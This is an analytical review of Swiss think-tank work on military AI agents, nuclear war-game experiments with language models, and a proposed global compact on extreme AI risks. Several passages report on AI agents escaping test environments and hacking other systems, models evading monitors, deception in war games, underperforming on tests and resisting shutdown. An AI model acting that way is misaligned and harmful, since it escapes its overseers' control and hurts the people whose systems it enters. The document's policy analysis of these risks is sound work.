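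AI agents spread to weaker actors because criminals can use tools that are too unreliable for armies. A fraudster whose agent fails 98 times out of 100 can still find 20 victims among 1,000 people, while an air-defence unit whose agent fails twice in 100 attempts may shoot down an airliner. This is one of the paper's best points because it explains why terrorists and criminals might adopt agents before armies do.

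This claim seems to conflict with another the authors make, that agents will make the strong stronger. They report that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres in 2025, with almost none in Africa or South America. Both claims can be true, because using a leading model can be cheap even though building one is very expensive. A militia could rent or steal a model that it could never train. Unless it had its own copy, it would depend on the few companies that make such models, and they could cut it off.

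### What the Spider Web raid cost

The main example of the shift towards attack in the physical world is Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025. Rickli and Knappe put the damage at $7 billion and the ratio of cost to damage at between 1:50,000 and 1:100,000, which implies that the whole raid cost $70,000 to $140,000.

That is roughly the price of the drones alone. Ukraine launched 117 of them, and each cost $600 to $1,000, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, which the paper cites. The total is therefore $70,200 to $117,000. The paper's other source, the International Intrigue newsletter article *Ukraine drones hit deep inside Russia*, gets 1:100,000 by comparing a single $500 drone with a single bomber, and does not calculate a ratio for the raid.

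Even the drones may have cost more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) priced them at around $2,000 each, but the founder of the company that developed them said $2,500 to $3,000, according to Best Kiev Guide's *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*. By the founder's figures, 117 drones would have cost between $292,500 and $351,000.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of getting the drones to the airfields. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, set up a logistics company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, rented offices and warehouses, bought five trucks and hired drivers. It hid the drones in wooden cabins with batteries and solar panels. According to CSIS, the planning took more than 18 months, and the Ukrainians smuggled in about 150 drones and 300 explosive charges. The SSU got its people out before the attack. Nobody has published the total cost, but salaries alone must have cost more than the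 drones.

The damage is just as uncertain. The figure of $7 billion comes from the attacker, the SSU, which also claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports that American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10. Early counts from photographs and videos confirmed 10 to 13 affected aircraft, according to Meduza (2025). Russian investigators put the damage at 2 billion roubles, according to Komersant's *The investigation has been completed*. That is about $25 million, less than the price of one bomber, so it is surely far too low.

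If the operation cost $3 million in all and did $3 billion of damage, the ratio would be 1:1,000, which would still support the paper's general point about cheap weapons. But the raid is weak evidence about agents, because people, including spies and lorry drivers, did most of what an agent would have to do. Pilots flew the drones by remote control over Russian mobile networks. CSIS thinks that AI probably helped with aiming and steadied the flight, but credits the success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics.

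### Language models in war games

Rickli and Knappe base their fear of escalation mostly on experiments in which language models play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, choose over 14 turns from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyber attack. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which governments would be unlikely to buy as an adviser.

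Jensen and colleagues tested seven models in 2025 with 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and they tended to recommend tougher action when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China or Russia. A government that changed supplier might therefore get more aggressive advice without noticing. But the models only chose from a list of answers and never had to respond to the consequences of their choices.

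Neither study shows whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, although Lamparth's team also found considerable agreement between the two overall.

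Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of these experiments. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and informed only the side whose choice it had changed.

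In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for the battlefield. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

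The last column needs a correction. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser step, which an accident then escalated to all-out war.

In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time. An adviser with these habits would have been dangerous in October 1962, when President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

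The effect of deadlines is even more relevant to nuclear command, because a president warned of incoming missiles would probably have ten minutes or less to decide. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of cases and lost to both rivals. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches against the other models. A ministry that had tested the model only in slow crises would have thought it cautious. Rickli and Knappe mention the deception in Payne's games, but not the deadlines.

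Several features of the game encouraged escalation. One side's leader had a reputation for unpredictability, some scenarios included a warning that a player's chance might not come again, and the aim was to win. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios that contained them. There were only 21 games, and at least one accident happened in 86% of them, so the models did not choose every nuclear step in the totals. People also do things in war games that they would not do in office. The experiment is good evidence that a model's restraint can depend on how somebody frames the problem, but it can't show how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

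Researchers have continued to widen these tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers escalation, but also the spread of nuclear weapons, efforts to prevent it, and arms control. These additional subjects are closer to what a foreign ministry would ask an AI system about day to day.

### Where catastrophe comes in

Little of the Geneva Paper is about catastrophic risk. Rickli and Knappe write that loss of effective human control "in its most extreme form" may pose catastrophic risks, and name two: biological hazards caused by agents, and agents in nuclear command, which they call speculative. They mention existential risk once, in connection with dangerous pathogens. They do not explain how an agent in a laboratory or command post would cause a disaster on that scale. Three months later, GCSP's director, Thomas Greminger, issued a warning mainly about extreme AI risks.

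Elsewhere, the paper uses the language of mass destruction more loosely. It cites analysts who regard drone swarms as a possible weapon of mass destruction, and suggests that agents may help to create "weapons of mass disinformation". False news can ruin an election or start a riot, but classing it with nuclear bombs makes it harder to see which dangers could kill millions.

It is fair to call an agent that runs a nuclear command system "speculative", since the paper names no government that plans one. The label is less reassuring for an agent that prepares a leader's briefing, the loophole that GCSP's nuclear experts had pointed out in 2024.

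The paper's passage on "rogue agents" comes closer to describing a mechanism. An agent may go rogue because its data are incomplete, its permissions are too broad, nobody is monitoring it, or an attacker has manipulated it. Highly autonomous agents could coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. The authors also worry that self-improving systems might change faster than people can check them. These points could form an argument about loss of control, but the authors discuss them under the spread of technology and do not connect them to their sentence about catastrophe.

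### What Rickli and Knappe recommend

They mostly recommend adopting agents carefully. Governments should set conditions when they buy agents, share information about them, and decide which tasks people may delegate and who supervises the result. Armed forces should attack their own agents to find weaknesses, prepare for hostile ones, pay for both simulated and physical tests, and adapt their doctrine. Policymakers should agree on definitions, standardise tests and risk assessments, report incidents, restrict misuse and coordinate their rules. Everyone should invest in securing agents against attack.

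An army could begin on much of this now, without waiting for a treaty. The list is also cautious, in that no item deals specifically with nuclear command, which the authors leave to further research, or sets a limit that no agent may cross. They consider bans on some uses possible in principle but unlikely, given the rivalry between states and the technology's many civilian uses. In 2024 Rickli helped write GCSP's call for a binding ban on some autonomous weapons. The authors suggest the CCW talks on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits as places for international discussion, but doubt that either will act quickly.

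They also recommend "polymath thinking" to connect engineers with policymakers. Rickli directs and Knappe coordinates GCSP's fellowship programme for this purpose, the Polymath Initiative, so they are hardly neutral judges of it, though it may well be useful.

### From April to December 2026

Rickli and Knappe wrote that agents had turned out to be "rather limited in their effectiveness". One of their main pieces of evidence was a test in which the best agents completed 25% of their tasks in a company staffed entirely by AI. They describe the setting as real-world, but the company was simulated, according to the article they cite, which Carnegie Mellon University published in June 2025. On the same page they cite METR, an independent group that tests AI, which had found that the length of the programming tasks leading models could complete, measured by the time a person needs, was doubling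 every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown almost threefold in the ten months since the Carnegie Mellon article.

Agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR estimated the same month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A timetable that puts a use "one to three years" away is therefore likely too slow for tasks where success is easy to check, such as programming.

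Rickli and Knappe's caution has held up better for work whose quality is harder to judge. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Models often relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. Both faults would also matter in intelligence analysis, so agents may be able to write military software long before they can be trusted to assess an enemy's intentions.

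The timetable was least accurate for cyber attacks. Rickli and Knappe wrote in April that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack, and they expected one within one to three years. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have now disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

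The table of military uses does not cover these intrusions because no army ordered them and no criminal paid for them. The passage on rogue agents fits much better, and the UN panel's conclusion that people had neglected basic cybersecurity matches the causes Rickli and Knappe list there. Better monitoring will help only up to a point. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated test environments, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions.

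An escaped agent could also cause an international crisis if its actions were mistaken for a deliberate attack, a possibility Rickli and Knappe do not explore. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry's servers by mistake, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American computers, and they would expect Washington to call it an accident even if it were deliberate. In Payne's games, too, only the side that had suffered an accident knew that it was one. GCSP's nuclear experts had proposed a channel through which governments could quickly alert one another to malfunctioning AI in nuclear systems. Rickli and Knappe want governments to monitor and report incidents with agents, but they do not suggest a similar channel for warning the country whose computers the agents have entered.

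## July 2026: the call for a global compact on extreme AI risks

In July 2026 GCSP helped launch a proposal that includes an international exchange for reporting AI incidents. The proposal comes from *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report by Strategic Foresight Group that calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The group, a Mumbai think tank, ran the earlier nuclear dialogue with GCSP. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, is the report's principal author.

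GCSP did a lot to promote the report but did not write it. It co-hosted the launch in Geneva on 6 July with the Red Cross federation (IFRC) and the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva organisation that works on digital technology and peace. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the city the same day. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026), a notice published on 8 July, carries the centre's usual disclaimer and adds that GCSP is not responsible for the report's accuracy.

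The group's main partner in this work is again the Future of Life Institute. According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026), the two have been trying since January 2025 to bring countries with substantial AI capabilities closer together on extreme risks. The new report finds that those countries are already converging, so the extent of that convergence is worth checking.

### What counts as extreme

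GCSP's invitation to the launch, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), describes extreme AI risks as "universal, irreversible, unpredictable and potentially catastrophic". The report names four such risks, which the ICT4Peace Foundation explains in its account of the launch.

AI could automate large cyberattacks by finding weaknesses and carrying out multi-stage operations. It could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, since non-experts with advanced models can already write laboratory protocols that approach expert quality. It could run manipulation campaigns on an unprecedented scale. People could also irreversibly lose control of systems that copy themselves, acquire resources, deceive their testers and improve themselves without supervision.

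The evidence differs from one risk to the next. Criminals and governments already use AI in cyberattacks. Someone with a good protocol for making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. For loss of control, the report relies on what it calls precursors, such as models that can copy themselves in experiments or deliberately do badly in tests.

The report oddly discusses AI in nuclear warning systems as part of its discussion of cyberattacks, although a faulty warning program can mislead a president even when no one has attacked it. Such a program may need far less computing power than a leading language model, so it could fall outside the rules that the report proposes for the most powerful systems.

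ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) drops manipulation and narrows the list of what the compact should prevent to two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and AI that could lead to irreversible loss of control. However, in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the GCSP, Waslekar speaks of four ultimate risks. The shorter list is better because people can usually recover from a propaganda campaign, even one that does great damage to their country.

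### The compact's five parts

Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the five parts of the proposed compact:

- An international accord would define unacceptable AI systems, including those that enable the development or operational use of weapons of mass destruction.
- A protocol would set common standards for identifying and managing the risks of frontier models.
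- An incident exchange would collect reports of accidents, near misses, dangerous test results and newly discovered vulnerabilities.
- A multilateral insurance facility would cover high-risk systems, and insurers would demand strict safety standards before they agreed to do so.
- A "two-key" rule would require both the developer and an independent body to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

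The minimum safeguards are to identify frontier models, test them before release, protect their weights and report serious incidents. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls.

Waslekar proposed applying these safeguards to models that reach a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations (FLOPs) in training and show abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days and 10²⁷ in about 290.

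States would align their own laws with the shared definitions and safeguards, without a central regulator. Countries without frontier developers could take part through what the report calls demand-side governance, by setting safety conditions for the AI they buy or allow into their markets. Brazil, for example, might let public hospitals buy only models that an approved laboratory had tested for biological misuse. An American company that wanted the contract would have to pass the test even if the US government didn't require it, and could then show the same certificate in South Africa.

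This is the report's most original idea, and it lets most of the world act without waiting for the United States and China. But it has less effect on the worst dangers than on ordinary products. Terrorists don't buy software through institutions such as hospitals. A developer could sell Brazil a well-tested model while running a more dangerous one in its own laboratory, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

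### What Greminger called existential

Greminger (2026) said at the launch that AI "poses existential risks for the future of humanity" (*Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*). He listed loss of control over autonomous systems, military escalation and unintentional nuclear war among the dangers, and said the risks were most acute in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. He said some of these dangers could come from deliberate misuse and others from systems that escape control or do not share human intentions. He did not specify which of them could end humanity.

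Greminger's evidence consisted mostly of other people's concerns. He cited warnings from pioneers of deep learning and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the field's leading scientists signed it, which is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but the statement gives no argument. Greminger also mentioned three "plausible – and frightening" scenarios in the report without describing them.

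He also quoted Pope Leo XIV's point that machines have no moral conscience and cannot bear responsibility for what they do. This is a strong objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, but it does not show that machines might kill everyone.

Greminger could have used better evidence. Five days earlier, the UN's scientific panel had published its findings on AI systems that resist being shut down, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was outpacing scientific understanding. Greminger mentioned the panel only as a sign of diplomatic progress. His opening address was short, but he spent much of it on who was afraid and explained little about how the disaster would happen, which was unlikely to persuade a sceptical ambassador.

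He narrowed his claim a month later in the South China Morning Post, writing that AI poses serious threats, "some of which are existential", but again he did not say which. GCSP reprinted the article as *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). The reprint carries GCSP's disclaimer, as does GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), an extract from his speech.

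### The case for American-Chinese cooperation

Greminger's argument for cooperation has five steps:

1. An unrestrained AI race could have devastating and irreversible consequences.
2. No responsible country wants to cause a catastrophe, so the United States and China both have a selfish reason to prevent one.
3. They need not trust each other or share values. Seeing the same threat may be enough, because similar fears can lead to similar safeguards.
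4. States with very different world views have reached agreements before, on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and recently on cybercrime and the oceans.
5. Washington and Beijing already appear to be exploring guardrails, so a light framework is within reach.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose the American government believes that slowing down would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 30% to 60%. It might fear the catastrophe and still decide to race. Greminger himself quoted President Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Shared fear leads to restraint only if each side expects the other to hold back too, which requires some way of checking.

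His two recent treaties don't help much. The United States did not sign the cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025. It has signed the ocean treaty, adopted in 2023, but had not ratified it when it came into force in January 2026. Neither treaty limits a technology that both powers think will decide which of them leads the world.

Non-proliferation is a better precedent, though a less comforting one. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while their combined arsenal grew. The guardrails that Greminger mentioned are of this kind. According to the Forbes article, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Such a protocol would be valuable, and neither country would have to give up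 its lead to accept it. But it would do nothing about a system that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory.

### Do governments mean the same thing?

The Forbes article says "nobody disputes" the four dangers, but then calls the fourth, loss of control, the most debated and difficult to define. Its evidence for agreement on safeguards also mixes laws, drafts and private rules.

| Safeguard | United States | China | Elsewhere |
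|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the most powerful models | A draft bill in Congress aims for one comparable to South Korea's | A standards framework has a special tier near 10²⁶ FLOPs | South Korean rules refer to about 10²⁶ FLOPs, but also consider capability and social impact |
| Testing before release | A planned voluntary scheme would give the government up to 30 days' access | The Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks | The EU imposes legal duties; the Emirati company G42 has its own rules |
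| Incident reporting | California and New York have laws, with a window of about 72 hours in New York | Frameworks require rapid reports of serious incidents | G42's rules provide for escalation |

There is some agreement here. Engineers in Shanghai and San Francisco test for many of the same abilities, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints a 2024 statement in which scientists from China and the West warned that loss of control or malicious use could lead to catastrophe. But a company's policy does not bind its government, and the American order that set up the voluntary scheme explicitly rejects mandatory licensing.

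A computing threshold is attractive because a number is easier to agree on than a verbal definition, but it will soon become inaccurate. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need about a ninth of that in two years and fall below the threshold. The report therefore recommends regular reviews and a test of actual abilities, which governments would also have to agree on.

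Manipulation would be much harder to define, because governments may disagree about whether a message is foreign propaganda or free speech. The ban on AI that enables the "operational use" of weapons of mass destruction could, if read literally, cover software that sorts satellite data for a nuclear warning centre. The nuclear powers would probably insist on an exception, and the compact would then leave out one of the dangers that brought GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group together.

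The report's list also omits the concentration of power. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an MIT study in which experts ranked this risk third, just behind dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. Governments may find it awkward to discuss because they would hold some of that power.

### Who would check?

Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its power supply, which gives them a rough idea of how much training it could do, but not of whether the company tested the finished model properly. The two-key rule would help if the independent body had its own engineers and full access to the model, but it would add little if that body only read the developer's test report.

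The rule also takes effect at release, but some dangerous behaviour occurs earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 were still being tested, so a requirement to test before release would not have stopped them. The compact would also need rules for containing a model inside the laboratory.

The incident exchange could at least have spread the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven design dimensions of such systems, including the policy goal and who submits reports. These choices are delicate for an exchange between rivals. An American company that finds a flaw in widely used software might have to tell Chinese officials before anyone has repaired it, and a detailed report on a failed biological safeguard could help a terrorist get round it. Governments could share a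 short warning with everyone and keep the technical details within a smaller group.

According to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, the report recommends mandatory reporting within about 72 hours. The Forbes article defends this deadline by pointing to aviation, nuclear power and public health, which it says did not wait for treaties. Nuclear power is a poor example, because governments adopted a convention on early notification only in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Moscow's first public announcement came about 68 hours after the explosion, which would have met a 72-hour deadline, but the fallout had already reached Sweden. A 72-hour deadline leaves enough time to write a useful report, but it is far too slow for raising an alarm about AI agents that can move between computers in minutes.

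### Is light regulation enough?

Greminger praised the compact as "a rather light form of regulation". He argued that a lighter agreement is more likely to win American support and that governments can strengthen it later. His argument is reasonable for cyberattacks and misuse, where a country can learn from a bad incident and tighten its rules.

But the report's own reasoning calls for something stricter. It recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that scientists concluded the risk was vanishingly small. The report asks whether anyone should tolerate "any risk that threatens the survival of civilization", and says developers should show that dangerous processes die out faster than they spread.

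Self-copying agents illustrate this standard. If 100 escaped agents each make an average of 0.8 new copies before somebody deletes them, the next generation has 80 and the one after that 64, and they die out after about 500 in all. If each makes 1.1 copies, the fiftieth generation has nearly 12,000. The physicists could do their calculation because they understood how heat escapes from burning gas. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent number for an AI system that may hide its abilities from its testers. A regulator applying this standard would have to forbid some experiments until developers could meet it, and a light framework would not give anyone that power.

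The insurance facility does not solve this problem. Insurers can price a cyberattack that costs $5 billion and refuse to cover a careless company, but no insurer could pay for 100 million deaths or compensate anyone after human extinction.

One of the launch's co-hosts wants firmer rules. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a binding agreement on loss of control and on the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Voluntary technical cooperation would come next, and everything else would stay with national governments. The UN's scientific panel would review the computing threshold. Stauffacher says his list of risks comes from the Strategic Foresight Group's report, but it omits manipulation.

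Stauffacher's model is bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards for the few banks whose collapse could endanger the whole system. The comparison supports Greminger's position more than Stauffacher intends. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force, and each member writes them into its own law. They work fairly well because national supervisors can inspect a bank's books and restrict its business. A light international agreement can be enough if national authorities are strong, but in AI they mostly are not yet.

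He is more convincing on why poorer countries would join. Most of them will not accept limits that seem to protect those who already have the technology, so he would offer them access to computing power and open models as part of the same agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contained a similar promise about peaceful nuclear technology, and he warns that much of the global South thinks the nuclear powers failed to keep it.

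Other proposals go beyond a binding core. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Canadian think tank CIGI, would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until developers have sufficient safety measures. It also proposes a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. This is closer to what the comparison with 1945 requires, but the United States would be very unlikely to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, favours a system centred on the UN, where the United States voted against even the appointment of a scientific panel's members.

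Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that large AI companies ward off regulation by filling the debate with possible future dangers, whereas cigarette makers did so by casting doubt on the evidence against their product. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes a recent warning from Anthropic seriously but says it should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The first criticism does not easily apply to the compact, which would put new duties on these companies. The second is harder to answer, because expensive tests and insurance could keep new competitors out.

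### Al-Rodhan and the moral status of machines

The philosopher and neuroscientist Nayef Al-Rodhan directs GCSP's department for geopolitics and global futures. In December 2025, his *Homo HURAQUS 2050* (Al-Rodhan, 2025) described a possible successor to humanity that combines humanoid robots, superintelligent AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. He asked what people would owe such beings, and by what right people could claim to come first.

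Al-Rodhan returned to the question in February 2026, writing in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* that a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice. An AI told to limit climate change might conclude that getting rid of humans was the most efficient way to do it. A conscious one might also develop a will to dominate and seize power grids, banks or nuclear command systems. These are thought experiments, and his evidence that superintelligence might arrive by 2040 consists of forecasts. But unlike Greminger, he describes how a catastrophe might happen.

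Al-Rodhan thinks today's AI is not conscious. He argues that machines will deserve moral consideration if they one day have subjective experience, but that giving full moral status to beings that are neither vulnerable nor accountable could weaken human dignity. He also ties dignity to intelligence and agency, not only to biology. That is hard to accept as it stands, because a newborn has very little intelligence or agency and plainly has dignity.

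Al-Rodhan's view conflicts with the compact in one practical case, when an AI system resists being switched off. The Strategic Foresight Group would treat this as a warning of lost control, while Al-Rodhan counts self-preservation among the traits that could raise a serious question about a machine's moral status. Yet a system may resist shutdown only to finish its task, which requires no feelings, so engineers can stop it first and discuss its moral status afterwards. Al-Rodhan calls for governance based on dignity and for philosophers, engineers and policymakers to work together, but he does not offer engineers a threshold or a test.

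### Qiushi and OpenAI

The case for convergence became stronger in the autumn. In September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that governments had learned to manage (Robinson and Üzümcü 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Unlike that agency, the compact would have no inspectors. A week later, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN to rein in the race to superintelligence but said the situation required practical solutions.

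The more surprising text came from China in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This is much better evidence for Greminger's third step than anything he had in July, because it concerns loss of control and not just terrorists, but it is not a government commitment to slow down.

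On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The proposal is stricter than the compact in that it would restrict what companies build as well as what they release. It is also closer to the standard that the Strategic Foresight Group drew from the 1945 test. But the agreement would be among companies, and a company that fell behind would have a strong reason to leave it.

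OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, or how well they predict text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word is as hard as choosing among ten equally likely ones. Unlike a count of training calculations, perplexity measures something the model can do. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Governments that want a shared threshold for dangerous AI will also have to agree on how to measure capability, with far less access to the models than OpenAI or Anthropic has.

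## How much of this work has entered Swiss policy

The Swiss government pays for much of the research at CSS and GCSP, and its officials know many of the authors. Even so, their work on AI has left few traces in official documents. The clearest is from 2019.

### An unpublished study

That year a federal working group examined what AI meant for Switzerland. Twelve officials from the defence ministry (VBS) and the foreign and finance ministries contributed VBS's report on security, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Cybersicherheit und Sicherheitspolitik* (AI in cybersecurity and security policy). They had commissioned a study each from EPFL and CSS, both dated April 2019. The CSS study is not public, but the officials list the three CSS papers it drew on: Fischer's 2018 paper on China, Fischer and Wenger's proposal for a neutral research hub, and a paper by Baezner, Maduz and Prior on intelligent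 protection systems for cities.

Parts of the federal report closely resemble Fischer and Wenger's paper. The officials wrote that large states see AI as a strategic resource, that a technology race has begun, and that the leading companies know more and hold more data than governments do. They also feared that a first-mover advantage could drive an arms race. But they didn't footnote CSS for any of these points, which many other people were also making in 2019. Without the study, outsiders can't tell which sentences came from CSS.

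The officials also expected AI to be important at least for evaluating information and supporting commanders, which resembles Niklas Masuhr's argument about AI behind the front. They were writing before a conference planned for mid-September, so they can't have taken the idea from his paper, which came out in October 2019. The unpublished study may already have contained it.

Two footnotes cite CSS. One accompanies a remark about cooperation with ETH Zurich. The other cites Fischer and Wenger's hub paper in support of science diplomacy, the use of research to build relations between states. Like Fischer and Wenger, the officials thought Switzerland had good prospects there as a credible country with high technical standards. But they did not recommend the international laboratory the paper proposed. They wanted a national test bed where Swiss specialists could train and check algorithms safely.

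They also left out Fischer's most specific advice, to check what other states gain from studying, investing and acquiring technology in Switzerland. Instead, they suggested looking for partners in technologically dynamic countries in Asia or the Middle East to hear a wider range of views. A government could do both only if it decided which kinds of knowledge to share.

In the 2019 report, the officials wrote that Switzerland must support GCSP's development as a platform for discussing security policy, including AI. GCSP went on to host a dialogue on AI in nuclear command, which is the closest match between the report and what happened later, but it reflects the centre's work as a host and not its researchers' views. The report does not mention foraus.

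CSS's influence is easier to check on subjects other than AI. Its briefing paper on defence cooperation, *Sicherheits- und verteidigungspolitische Kooperation der Schweiz in Europa*, dated 24 August 2022, is on the government's website. It sets out options for working more closely with NATO and the EU. That September the government published a report that called for more international cooperation, and anyone can compare the two texts. Since the government published a study on its relations with NATO, it could probably also publish a seven-year-old one on AI.

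### What the officials meant by losing control

The 2019 report comes close to discussing loss of control in two places. The officials warned that autonomous weapons might one day become so independent that humans no longer had the necessary control over them. They also described how people could lose control of a power grid or payment system without any machine disobeying them. As AI takes over the monitoring, staff become passive and lose their skills. Systems react to one another faster, and some of the resulting processes are almost impossible to predict or understand.

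Suppose a grid control room has 50 disturbances a year and AI deals with 49 of them. If five teams share the shifts equally, each team will handle one about every five years, and it will probably be difficult. This danger does not depend on superintelligence or a hostile state, and Switzerland could reduce it on its own, for example by making the teams practise without the software. It deserved more attention than it later received. The CSS paper on cities may have contributed to the passage, but the officials do not cite it there.

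### The foreign ministry's lawyers

In December 2019 the Federal Council asked the foreign ministry (FDFA) to assess how global rules on AI come about. The ministry's report, *Artificial intelligence and international rules* (2022), cites CSS once. The citation is to a 2018 article by Matthias Leese, for an example of predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes such as burglaries. The report does not mention GCSP or foraus.

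The ministry's international lawyers were responsible for the report, which helps explain this. They distinguished five levels of rules: treaties; non-binding principles; national laws that affect other countries; technical standards and companies' own rules; and de facto rules that companies create by building something. A phone maker that scans its customers' pictures for illegal material, for example, may set a precedent before any parliament has debated the matter. The report devotes only a few sentences to military AI.

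Kohler and colleagues had urged Switzerland to support the Global Partnership on AI. The ministry explained in the report that Switzerland had not joined because the partnership had so far taken very little concrete action.

On China, the ministry was more careful than Fischer, who had read the 2017 plan as a direct race with the United States. It said the plan aimed to make China the leading centre for AI innovation by 2030, and noted that China had published no document explicitly referring to a technology competition with the United States and the EU. The ministry evidently did not copy this passage from her paper.

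The ministry agreed with Fischer and Wenger that neutrality makes Switzerland credible, though it did not cite them. The report is dated 13 April 2022, about six weeks after Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, but it does not discuss whether the sanctions might change anyone's opinion of Switzerland's credibility.

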